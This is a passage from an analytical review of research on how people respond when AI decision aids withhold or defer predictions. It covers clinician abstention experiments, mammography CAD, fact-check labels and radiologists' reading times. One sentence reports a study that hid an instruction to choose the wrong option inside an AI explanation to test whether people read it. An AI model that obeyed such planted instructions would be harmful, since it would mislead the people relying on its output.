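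Compared with showing unreliable predictions, withholding them prevents 70 false alarms per 1,000 decisions but adds five misses, so withholding is better unless a miss is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The abstaining version looks worse than no AI, with about the same number of false alarms and 55 more misses.

The 2025 analysis tested these differences separately for diagnosis and treatment. Showing unreliable predictions significantly lowered the accuracy of both and significantly raised false positives. When the AI abstained, neither kind of accuracy differed significantly from the no-AI baseline. Missed treatments did rise significantly under abstention, by about 35% in relative terms, but the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. The evidence that people don't decide as if the AI were absent therefore comes mainly from missed treatments.

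The 2025 treatment figures are close to those in the table, with accuracy of 64%, 53% and 58% and false positives of 38%, 53% and 40%. For diagnosis in 2025, however, accuracy recovered almost completely under abstention (66%, 56%, 64%) and false positives fell below the level without AI (27%, 43%, 21%). This difference between diagnosis and treatment is important for explaining the extra misses.

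A hospital may still be better off with the model than without it. In the 2025 analysis, where the model's predictions were reliable, the accuracy of treatment decisions rose from 77% without AI to 83% with the abstaining version. On the withheld conditions, accuracy fell by the same six points, from 64% to 58%. If both changes are real, the abstaining model improves treatment overall as long as it withholds fewer than half of its predictions.

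### Worse judgment or a higher bar?

A clinician who misses more cases of heart failure may have become worse at telling patients who have it from patients who don't, or she may be just as good at this but want more evidence before she says yes. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, distinguishes these two explanations.

The theory treats each patient as producing some amount of evidence for the condition in the clinician's mind. Patients with the condition produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ and measures discrimination. When $d'$ is zero, the clinician can't tell the groups apart. The criterion $c$ is the amount of evidence at which she starts to say "disease", measured from the midpoint between the two averages. She leans towards "no disease" when $c$ is positive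 and towards "disease" when it is negative.

Both follow from the error rates. If $H$ is the share of present conditions that she catches (one minus the false-negative rate), $F$ is the false-positive rate and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Without AI, for instance, the revised figures give $H = 0.69$ and $F = 0.40$, so $z(H) \approx 0.50$ and $z(F) \approx -0.25$. That makes $d'$ about 0.75 and $c$ about −0.12. Jabbour and colleagues did not make this calculation. It is only illustrative, because it treats averages over many clinicians and patients as if they described one clinician.

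| | $d'$, revised figures | $c$, revised figures | $d'$, 2025 diagnosis | $c$, 2025 diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| All predictions shown | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Abstention with notice | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Showing clinicians the unreliable predictions removed most of their ability to tell patients with a condition from patients without it, whichever figures one uses. With the revised figures, they could barely tell the two groups apart.

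For abstention, the two sets of figures suggest different explanations. On the revised figures, clinicians got worse at telling positive cases from negative ones and also became more reluctant to say yes. If only their criterion for saying yes had changed, from −0.12 to 0.01, false negatives would have risen from 31% to about 36% and false positives would have fallen from 40% to about 35%. If only their discrimination had worsened, false negatives would have risen to about 37% and false positives to about 46%. Each change accounts for roughly half of the extra false negatives, and their effects on false positives nearly cancel out.

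According to the 2025 diagnosis figures, clinicians distinguished disease from no disease just as well when the AI announced it was abstaining as they did without AI. The only effect was that they needed stronger evidence to diagnose disease. If that is right, the notice did not impair their judgment of the evidence, and a designer might fix the problem by correcting whatever made them lean towards "no disease". But if clinicians did become worse at telling the two apart, correcting that lean would reduce misses while adding false alarms, and they would still do worse than without AI.

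The data are too imprecise to show which is right. For treatment, the 2025 estimate of false positives under abstention had a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 59%. That interval is much wider than the difference between the 41% in the revised figures and the 35% that a pure change of criterion would produce.

### Did clinicians read the notice as "no disease"?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. This is plausible for people used to alarms that stay silent when nothing is wrong.

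If clinicians did read the notice this way, they should have said yes less often to every withheld condition, including those the patient didn't have. That would raise misses and lower false positives. The 2025 diagnosis figures are consistent with this, since false positives fell from 27% to 21%. But for treatment, false positives didn't fall (38% without AI, 40% with the notice), nor did they in the revised figures. So this explanation can't by itself account for the treatment results, although treatment is where the rise in misses was statistically significant.

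This explanation doesn't hold up even if doctors treat on suspicion. A clinician who rates pneumonia at 40 may still prescribe antibiotics because waiting can be dangerous, so her treatments need not follow her diagnoses closely. But if the notice made her less suspicious, she should still prescribe fewer unnecessary treatments, even if the drop is smaller than the drop in unnecessary diagnoses. Treating on suspicion would also protect patients against missed treatments, yet those increased.

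The researchers anticipated this misreading, so before showing participants the abstaining version, they asked them what a deferral means. The possible answers were that the model believes the condition is absent, that it believes the condition is present, or that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and leaves the assessment to the clinician. Participants couldn't continue until they chose the third. The extra misses occurred even though all 134 participants had chosen the correct definition at least once.

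This counts against the idea that clinicians didn't know what the notice meant, but it doesn't rule out that the notice influenced them. Picking the correct sentence from a list is easier than applying it several minutes later to an incomplete row of scores. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised experiment with 91 medical residents in Brazil, notes that attempts to protect physicians from bias by improving how they reason have largely failed. The definition also didn't tell clinicians that the model's predictions for these conditions were unreliable, which they would have wanted to know. It told them only that the model was choosing not to give its input.

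Any clinician who took the notice as reassurance was mistaken in this experiment. About half of the conditions with unreliable predictions were present, since always giving the more common answer for them would have been right 53.5% of the time. In the wider set of patients used to set the model's thresholds, 31% had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD. The 45 patients in the experiment may have had higher rates, but if anything, the notice should have made a well-informed clinician slightly more suspicious that the condition was present.

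### Did the visible diagnoses crowd out the missing one?

Jabbour and colleagues' other explanation is that the predictions left on the screen led to *availability bias*, in which people tend to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who has just read a high score for pneumonia may give less thought to heart failure.

In a similar problem known as "satisfaction of search", a radiologist who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*). The original explanation was that people stop looking once they have found something, but tests of it have had mixed results. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report new evidence for early stopping from a task where people looked for faint faces in pictures of natural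 scenes.

The analogy to the clinician experiment is imperfect because the survey asked about all three conditions, so nobody could stop before reaching heart failure. But a clinician could stop searching the record. A clinician who has accepted pneumonia as the cause may never go back to the examination notes, where swollen ankles suggest heart failure, and may then rate heart failure as unlikely because she remembers no sign of it. That would lower her discrimination as well as raise her threshold for diagnosing heart failure. This explanation fits the revised figures better than a simple misreading of the notice does.

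Experiments designed to produce availability bias work differently. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, participants first judged whether given diagnoses were plausible for a set of patients. They then diagnosed new patients who resembled the earlier ones but had different diseases. The expected mistake is to give the new patient the remembered disease. If the visible predictions in the clinician experiment had the same effect, clinicians should have diagnosed the visible conditions too often.

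A rough check in the 2025 analysis found no sign of this. For conditions with reliable predictions, the false-positive rate for diagnosis was 11% both in the group that saw all predictions and in the group that saw the abstaining version. However, these figures include patients for whom the model withheld nothing, which would dilute any difference. They also wouldn't show whether a clinician judged pneumonia correctly but neglected heart failure because of it.

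The data that Jabbour and colleagues already have should allow a sharper check. If seeing one diagnosis leads clinicians to overlook the one the AI withheld, they should miss the withheld diagnosis most often when the model gives a high score to either of the other two, and rarely when it rates both as unlikely. If clinicians read the notice as "no disease", the other scores should make little difference. A high score for one condition can also be a legitimate reason to doubt a second cause, so the comparison would need to allow for how often the conditions really occur together in these patients.

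Misreading and crowding out need different remedies. Explaining the notice better would help if clinicians misread it, but would do little if the other scores crowd out the withheld condition. In that case, a designer could ask for the clinician's own judgment on that condition before showing the other scores. A tool that answers only one question, as the camera-trap AI did, has no other answers to cause crowding out, so the extra misses might not appear there at all.

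### A small rise in difficulty

Jabbour and colleagues had expected the notice to make cases seem harder, because clinicians would infer that the model had struggled. The average difficulty rating did rise, from 1.17 without AI (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.21) to 1.27 with the notice (1.23 to 1.32). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to one clinician in ten raising their rating by one step.

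The change fits better with clinicians noticing that the model had left something open than with their simply taking the notice as good news, since a patient with one condition ruled out should seem easier. In 2025, the researchers suggested that clinicians might then switch from quick recognition to slow, deliberate analysis, and cited earlier work linking such analysis to more diagnostic errors. This remains a guess, because the researchers measured neither how clinicians reasoned nor how long they spent on each withheld condition.

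### Who missed more?

In the 2025 analysis, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter medical training than physicians, followed unreliable predictions much more than physicians did. Their diagnostic accuracy fell from 72% without AI to 51% with the predictions shown, and rose to 66% with the notice. Physicians' accuracy was 65%, 59% and 63% in the same three conditions.

Training made less difference to the effect of the notice. Missed diagnoses rose by 10 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (from 32% to 42%) and by 7 points among physicians (from 41% to 48%). Longer training seems to protect people from bad advice better than it protects them from missing diagnoses when advice is absent. This comparison is shaky, though, because only 66 participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The researchers didn't test the subgroup differences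 for significance because the groups were too small. Without AI, the less trained group missed fewer diagnoses than the physicians, which also suggests that these numbers are noisy.

In an exploratory split by previous AI use, false negatives rose by 13 points in one group and by 2 in the other. The larger rise seems to have been among clinicians who had not used AI before, since they made up about 70% of the sample and the overall rise was 11 points.

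The split between clinicians who had used AI and those who hadn't doesn't show that experience removes the problem, so it gives hospitals no basis for expecting the problem to fade as staff get used to the system. Clinicians who had used AI weren't randomly selected and may differ from the others in age, workplace or interest in technology. They also may not have used a system that abstains, and someone whose earlier tools always gave an answer would have learned nothing about what a missing answer means. A trial could test whether experience itself helps by randomly assigning some clinicians to practice with deferrals and telling them afterwards which conditions were present.

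### The no-AI cases always came first

The most serious weakness is in the comparison on which the whole result depends. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two versions of the model, but they didn't randomise whether a clinician's AI cases came early or late. Anything that changed during the roughly 20-minute survey would therefore look like an effect of the AI.

By the later cases, participants may have been tired or in a hurry to finish and collect their $50 gift card, and so read the records less closely and overlooked more. Practice may instead have made them better, in which case the true effect of the notice is larger than the measured one. The comparison with no AI can't show which happened.

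The two AI groups don't have this problem, because both saw their AI cases at the same point in the survey. Their false positive rates differed by 14 points (55% against 41%), and their false negative rates by only one (41% against 42%). The randomised part of the experiment supports the claim that withholding unreliable predictions prevents false positives. It provides little evidence on whether the notice causes false negatives, since the clinicians in the other group were missing conditions because they were shown unreliable predictions. The difference in rated difficulty (1.20 against 1.27) also comes from the randomised comparison, so fatigue can't explain it.

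Because the six AI cases appeared in random order, comparing results by position can partly test whether tiredness caused the misses. If it did, clinicians should have missed more in their ninth case than in their fourth. If the miss rate stayed level across the six cases, the notice, or the predictions beside it, would be a more likely cause.

Another limit is that the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and no real model has that information. A hospital has to rely on a rule such as a confidence threshold, which would hide some correct predictions and show some that were confidently wrong, so the scores next to the notice would be less trustworthy. The mix of withheld conditions would also differ. In this experiment, they were conditions on which the patient's record misled the model. The record may have misled people too, since without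 AI, clinicians in the 2025 analysis diagnosed 66% of these conditions correctly, compared with 80% of the conditions with reliable predictions.

The written cases leave out much of what happens on a ward. A clinician there can re-examine the patient, order a heart ultrasound or wait to see whether a diuretic helps, and a diagnosis missed in the morning may be corrected by the afternoon. She also gets interrupted, has other patients to care for and is accountable for the outcome. Jabbour and colleagues expect this pressure might change how much clinicians rely on AI, but they can't say in which direction.

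Finally, the experiment had no group in which the model's prediction was withheld without clinicians being told. Unlike the no-AI baseline, the abstention group saw the notice, saw the model's other predictions, and knew that a model was involved. Any of these differences could have caused the extra misses. If clinicians who saw only the remaining scores, with no mention of the withheld condition, missed just as many, rewording the notice would be the wrong fix. If they missed more, the notice would be reducing misses, though not to the level of clinicians deciding without AI.

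## What do people infer when the AI shows nothing and gives no reason?

Jabbour and colleagues displayed a notice wherever they hid a prediction. Without that notice, a clinician who sees scores for pneumonia and COPD but none for heart failure has to guess whether the model found no sign of heart failure, produced an uncertain result, or never checked for heart failure because of a fault.

Much of the evidence on how people make these inferences comes from games about disclosure, older mammography software, and labels on news posts, none of which involve an AI that defers.

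### Why silence can mean the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, developed an economic argument for treating silence as bad news. Imagine that inspectors have given five restaurants hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each owner can put the certificate in the window for free or leave it out, but can't fake one. Diners know all this and pay according to the score they expect.

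- If every window is bare, diners expect the average score of 3. The owners with a 4 or a 5 can do better by showing their certificates.
- Once they do, a bare window can only mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. The owner with a 3 now gains by showing it.
- That leaves the 1 and the 2, which average 1.5, so the owner with the 2 shows it as well.
- Only the owner with the 1 has nothing to gain, and diners can treat a bare window as a 1.

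Economists call this process *unravelling*. It finishes only if diners follow the reasoning all the way through. If they assume every bare window means a 3, the owners with a 1 and a 2 can keep those numbers hidden, and diners overrate them by 1.5 points on average.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

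An AI defers because a fixed rule applies to the case. Unlike the restaurant owner with the 1, it has no interest in looking good. In the German screening software, examinations with middling scores get neither a tag nor an alert, so a radiologist who treated the missing output as the worst possible news would be badly wrong.

A better comparison is with a restaurant that inspectors haven't reached yet. Suppose there are ten restaurants, of which five have scores from 1 to 5 and five have no certificate to show, though their hygiene would also average 3. The owners with a 5, a 4 and a 3 still gain by showing their certificates. But then the bare windows belong to the 1, the 2 and five restaurants that average 3, and the expected score behind a bare window is

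$$\frac{1+2+5\times 3}{7} \approx 2.6.$$

The owner with the 2 now does better by staying silent, so the process stops there. A bare window is then a mildly bad sign rather than the worst possible one. If every bare window came from a missing inspection, people could infer nothing about the score from it.

An uncertain AI is close to that last case, unless it defers more often on sick patients than on healthy ones. (The company selling the AI is another matter. A hospital that asks how accurate the system is on the cases it defers, and gets no figure, has good reason to suspect a poor one.)

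So the economists' method applies to deferral even though their conclusion doesn't. To know what silence means, a person has to know the rule that produces it. The laboratory receivers had an easier problem because they could work out the sender's motive, yet many still inferred too little from silence. People who work with software have often inferred too much.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

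Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an early kind of software for reading mammograms. It marked areas where its analysis suggested an abnormality. The reader, a radiologist or other trained professional, was supposed to study the films as usual, then look at the marks, then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If a mammogram had no marks, the software had analysed it and found nothing that passed its threshold.

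In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied R2 ImageChecker, software that marks mammograms. In a British trial with 50 readers, its marks had not significantly changed how many cancers or healthy women readers judged correctly. But that trial included only about 16 cancers the software had missed. Alberdi's group wanted to know what readers do when the software fails, so they assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas on 11, and put no marks on 9.

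Twenty readers judged these cases with the software's output. They did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output, to see whether the cases were simply hard.

| Correct decisions | With the software's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers without marks | 21% | 46% |
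| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, without marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, since even readers without the software recalled fewer than half of the unmarked cancers. But readers who could see that the software had marked nothing recalled less than half as many as those readers did. All 20 readers with the software cleared the same two unmarked cancers. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one of those cancers and four recalled the other.

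After six experienced readers had reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, the researchers classed six of the cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software's output and 54% without it. This comparison is less extreme but covers only five cancers. It may also exclude some cancers that were detectable, because the published percentages imply that readers without the output recalled roughly a third of the "undetectable" unmarked cancers, compared with about one in twenty for readers who had it.

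A bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software also did nine points worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That gap may be due to chance. But if this group was less inclined to recall patients in general, the missing marks account for only about 16 of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers. Sixteen points is still a large difference, and the group with the software had twice as many radiologists as the other (12 against 6), which should have helped it if anything.

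Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, and may also have dismissed ambiguous features because the software hadn't marked them. The second explanation would mean that readers used the software to judge abnormalities, when its designers had built it only to find them. The figures can't be used to separate these explanations, because both would make readers clear more women, healthy or not. On the unmarked cases, readers with the software did miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. A rough signal-detection calculation, like the one for the clinicians, attributes about 20 of the 25 points to readers needing stronger evidence to recall anyone, and the rest to a poorer ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

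The higher bar can be useful. Alberdi's group reanalysed the original trial, in which every reader had judged every case both with and without the software. They found that the output moved readers towards the right answer on healthy women they had been unsure about, but they found no such shift for women with cancer. The researchers think the absence of marks reassured readers, an effect the software's designers hadn't planned.

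#### Was it reasonable to be reassured?

In the original trial, the absence of marks was some evidence that a woman did not have cancer. A third of the women in the trial had cancer, but only 12% to 18% of those whose mammograms had no marks did, based on the counts that Alberdi and colleagues give. It was therefore sensible for a reader to relax a little when she saw no marks, though she still had to trust what she saw on the mammogram when it conflicted with the software's output.

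All 20 readers in the group with the software had taken part in that trial, but what they had learned there was much less true of the new set of cases, in which 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. The researchers wanted the readers to behave as before, so they didn't tell them that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

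The same thing could happen in a clinic outside an experiment. If a hospital updates its software, changes a threshold or starts screening a different group of patients, the absence of a mark can mean something different even though the screen looks the same.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to current practice. The readers looked at films on a light box and checked the marks on a paper printout. They had got to know the software in the original trial, where it marked most of the healthy cases, so a mammogram without marks was unusual and may have reassured them. Alerts are rare in the German screening programme, so radiologists there may find the absence of one less reassuring, or they may stop noticing it. The finding that does carry over is that trained professionals used missing output as evidence after researchers had instructed them to study the films first.

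The habit of relaxing when the system shows nothing is more dangerous with deferral than it was with CAD. If a system shows nothing when its confidence is low, a radiologist with this habit will be less careful with exactly the cases the system couldn't resolve.

### Headlines without a warning

Social media companies ran into a similar problem when they began putting warnings on false news. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so a headline without a warning may be one they checked and found true, or one they never looked at. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Implied Truth Effect* that people would trust such headlines too much.

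They began with a Bayesian model. In a simplified version, where fact-checkers never make mistakes, let $t$ be the share of headlines that are true and $k$ the share that fact-checkers have checked. Every true headline goes without a warning, and so does every false one that nobody has checked. So

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no warning}) = \frac{t}{t + (1-t)(1-k)}.$$

If fact-checkers put warnings on the false headlines they check, a headline without a warning is more likely to be true than one picked at random, however few they check. If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers have checked three-quarters of them, a headline without a warning has an 80% chance of being true. If they have checked only a tenth, the chance is about 53%.

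Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments with American online workers. In one, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 1 ("very accurate"), the tag lowered the average rating of tagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the average rating of untagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are tiny, and many participants may not have noticed or understood the tags.

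The other experiment made the labels hard to miss. It asked 1,568 people which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing and, for some of them, stamped "FALSE" in red across 12 of the 16 false ones. These people were less willing to share the stamped headlines (16.1%, against 29.8% for false headlines in a group that saw no stamps). But they were more willing to share the unstamped false headlines (36.2%) and the true headlines (44.5%, against 40.9% in the group that saw no stamps).

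With effects of this size, stamps would reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if fact-checkers managed to stamp about a third of them. (The side effect might shrink if people realised how few headlines anyone checks.)

It was reasonable for participants to give the unstamped headlines more credit. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so a missing stamp was good evidence that a headline was true, exactly as strong as the formula gives for $t = 0.5$ and $k = 0.75$. But the four false ones among them got the same extra credit. An AI that flags only suspicious cases has this side effect even when its users understand it perfectly.

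### When a missing label means nothing

In a newer study, a missing label seems to have affected people even though it carried no information about whether a social media post's claim was true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the posts had photographs or other human-made images, and half had AI-generated ones. Half of the posts of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels. For the others, most or all of the AI-generated images carried the label "AI-Generated".

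The label describes how the picture was made, and in this set of posts neither its presence nor its absence had anything to do with whether the claim was true. Yet people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims next to human-made images than people who saw no labels. On the labelled images, they correctly rejected more false claims (84.9%, against 82.1% without labels) but were also less willing to believe true ones. Over all the posts, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a $d'$ of 0.47 to 0.41.

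Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have thought the platform would label anything false, which would be an implied truth effect based on misunderstanding the label. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI-generated images and away from ordinary misleading photographs.

The results suggest reduced attention somewhat more than a deliberate inference from the missing label. Someone who takes a missing label as a sign of truth should believe more of the unlabelled claims, both true and false, as Pennycook's participants did with headlines. Among the posts with human-made images, however, the labels raised belief only in the false claims and made no detectable difference to the true ones. People doubted many of the true claims, so belief in them had room to rise, though the effect may have been too small to detect.

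As with the clinicians' extra misses, a better explanation helps only if people have misunderstood what it means when the AI shows nothing. A radiologist focused on the tagged examinations may know what a missing tag means and still look less closely at the untagged ones.

Suspicion of the labels does not seem to protect people either. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% said afterwards that they had noticed AI-generated images without a label, although there were none. (The question was leading, so the true level of suspicion was probably lower.) These participants apparently doubted that the labelling was complete, which should have made them wary of unlabelled posts.

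Other researchers haven't always found an effect on unlabelled items. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and saw no spillover to the unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think this difference may come from the use of text instead of pictures. The effect also probably depends on whether people believe they are looking at a mixture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought the set contained both kinds. Users of an AI that defers some cases and answers others nearly always face such a mixture.

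### Does explaining the silence help?

The mammogram readers and the people who judged headlines had some justification for trusting items without a mark or a warning, but the people who judged the photographs had none. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a short explanation would keep the good inferences and remove the bad ones.

Before the sharing experiment began, Pennycook and colleagues told participants who would see only "FALSE" stamps that a headline without one could be either unchecked or checked and found true. These participants still gave the unstamped headlines extra credence. Asked afterwards what a missing stamp meant, 38.3% answered that fact-checkers had checked the headline and verified it, and only 6.3% volunteered that it could be either. Since every participant got the explanation, we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect would have been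 larger without it. The clinicians in the abstention experiment also missed more conditions, although each had chosen the correct definition of a deferral.

Both explanations were given in advance, so people had to remember and apply them. Changing what appeared on the headlines worked much better. A third group in the sharing experiment saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones, so a headline without a stamp could only be unchecked. The share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell to 16.0%, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

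The effect reversed slightly. People in this group were less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all. For false headlines, the figures were 26.9% and 29.8%, and the drop for true headlines was similar. Half of the unstamped headlines were now true, the same as in the full set, so a missing stamp was no reason for extra doubt. Perhaps unstamped headlines looked unattractive beside ones stamped "TRUE", or people worried about how sharing something unchecked would look.

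A designer of a deferring AI could copy this by giving every case a visible status, such as "analysed, nothing found", "analysed, no confident result" or "not analysed". The German radiologist would then no longer have to work out what a missing tag means. The small reversal suggests, though, that she might become a little too suspicious of the cases with no confident result. None of the experiments on CAD, headlines or photographs tested such statuses with an AI that defers. The camera-trap notice did replace silence with a message, but it gave no reason for the deferral. We therefore don't yet know whether stating a reason corrects a wrong inference about an AI's silence.

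Experience might also teach people what silence means. The finding by Jin and colleagues applies to receivers without repeated feedback, and a player who learns after every round what the sender was hiding may well become more sceptical. Radiologists rarely get such feedback. If a radiologist clears a woman whose cancer the software left unmarked, the cancer may not be found until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, and the radiologist may never hear of it.

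## Does a deferral notice change effort and confidence?

A deferral notice could change a decision-maker's effort, confidence or willingness to leave a question open, and it could change any one of these without the other two. For example, a volunteer who reads "AI model deferred" above a photograph of empty-looking grassland might study the photograph for longer. She might instead spend the same time on it but feel less sure of her answer, or decide that somebody else should look at it.

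*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes how psychologists connect confidence and effort. People judge how likely they are to get a task right from cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind, then use that judgment to decide whether to keep working, stop, or pass the task on. Someone who feels very confident stops because she thinks she has the answer, but someone with very little confidence may also stop because more work seems pointless. A notice that makes people less sure could therefore raise their effort or lower it. For example, a volunteer who was certain that the grass was empty might look again, while one who was already struggling might just guess.

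The experiments in that work show confidence changing while the way people do the task stays the same. In one, 149 German real estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. In the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, and some had first seen an explanation of how the AI weighs the information in general. Where its reasoning differed from their own, they became less overconfident. They handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over, but didn't change how they solved the rest. (A person who receives a deferred case can't hand it back to the AI, so she would need a colleague or another test.)

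### What to measure

Researchers usually measure effort by recording how long a person takes to answer each case, and with an eye tracker they can also record where the person looks. They measure confidence by asking after each answer how sure the person is, then comparing the replies with how often the person is right. To measure willingness to leave a question open, they have to offer "I don't know" or a second opinion as an option and count how often people take it.

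The experiments on notices used looser measures of effort and confidence. Hemmer and colleagues recorded self-efficacy, which is a belief about the task in general, not confidence in one answer. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians how difficult each case was, which doesn't measure effort, because a clinician may give up quickly on a difficult case or work on one until it seems easy. In the revised analysis, the 95% intervals for the average difficulty ratings without AI (1.11 to 1.23) and with the notice (1.20 to 1.35) overlap slightly, and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

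### Did people concentrate harder?

The best-known explanation for why a notice helps is that people infer that the case is hard and concentrate more. Bondi and colleagues proposed this without any timing data, and they encourage other researchers to collect timings to find out why the notice helped.

When the researchers studied how people follow predictions, they measured confidence by how close an answer was to the "definitely" ends of the scale. Those existing answers would also show whether people chose "definitely" less often after a notice. If they did, the notice made them less sure, whether or not they looked any longer.

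Timings would help measure effort, but they are easy to misread. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people took a mean of 13.2 seconds over a final decision, but a median of only 5.9. A few very slow answers can raise the mean that much, and some may come from people who stepped away from the task. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in the AI's explanation, and most people didn't follow it. They did about as well on the task as people in an earlier laboratory version, so skipping the explanation doesn't seem to have hurt them much. In their galaxy experiment, Pesenti and colleagues checked attention more simply, by excluding anyone who left the browser tab more than once, which left 226 of the 300 people recruited.

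People also speed up with practice. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants who compared pairs of social media posts spent 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. An experiment that always puts the cases without AI first, as the clinician study did, would therefore make people look slower without AI even if the AI had no effect.

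People may also take longer because they have no advice. In an experiment from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people without a time limit on the screen averaged 63 seconds per task with no AI and 48 seconds when they saw its advice first, though the averages are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made no detectable difference to how fast people answered. If people do slow down when a notice replaces advice, the likeliest reason may be that they now have to work out the answer themselves. The extra time doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, the people without AI were right 58% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw the advice.

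Whether extra effort is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer and the time available. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a difficult wildlife image takes a person 5 to 10 seconds, and that their system would send people about 1,000 images a month, which is at most three hours of work. If a notice doubled the time people spend on each image and raised accuracy by the 3.5 points in the experiment, the charity would spend up to three more hours a month to get 35 more correct answers, or up to about five minutes for each. That may be worthwhile for a rare animal, but a radiologist with a full worklist may not have the time.

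### Reading times in German breast screening

Eisemann and colleagues recorded how long radiologists spent on each examination. Examinations that fall between the two cut-offs are unclassified and never get a "normal" tag or an alert.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the highly suspicious group. The mean was 39 seconds for those tagged "normal" and 67 seconds for all the others combined.

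The unclassified examinations were harder, so we can't conclude that radiologists read more carefully because the AI left a case to them. Among women whose examinations at least one radiologist read in the AI-supported viewer, 23% of those without a "normal" tag went to a consensus conference, compared with 5% of those with one. The tag itself may account for some of this gap, if it made radiologists less suspicious. A radiologist who sees a possible tumour has to compare views, zoom in and mark the finding, with or without an AI. The alert also adds time, because a radiologist who gets one has to look at the images again.

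The radiologists' choice of software distorts the times further. They could choose a viewer for each examination, and the tag was already visible when they did. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues could measure times only in the AI-supported viewer, so the unclassified examinations with a recorded time are those a radiologist chose to read there. Those radiologists may be slower or faster than the ones who switched. The AI-supported viewer also had a list that showed only the "normal" examinations, one after another, for faster reading. For part of the study, it lacked a function for enlarging all four images at once, which may have slowed radiologists down on the examinations that needed a closer look.

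Without times from the ordinary software, we can't tell how long the same examinations would have taken with no tags. The 14-second gap between the medians could come entirely from differences in case difficulty, or partly from radiologists hurrying through examinations that the AI had called normal.

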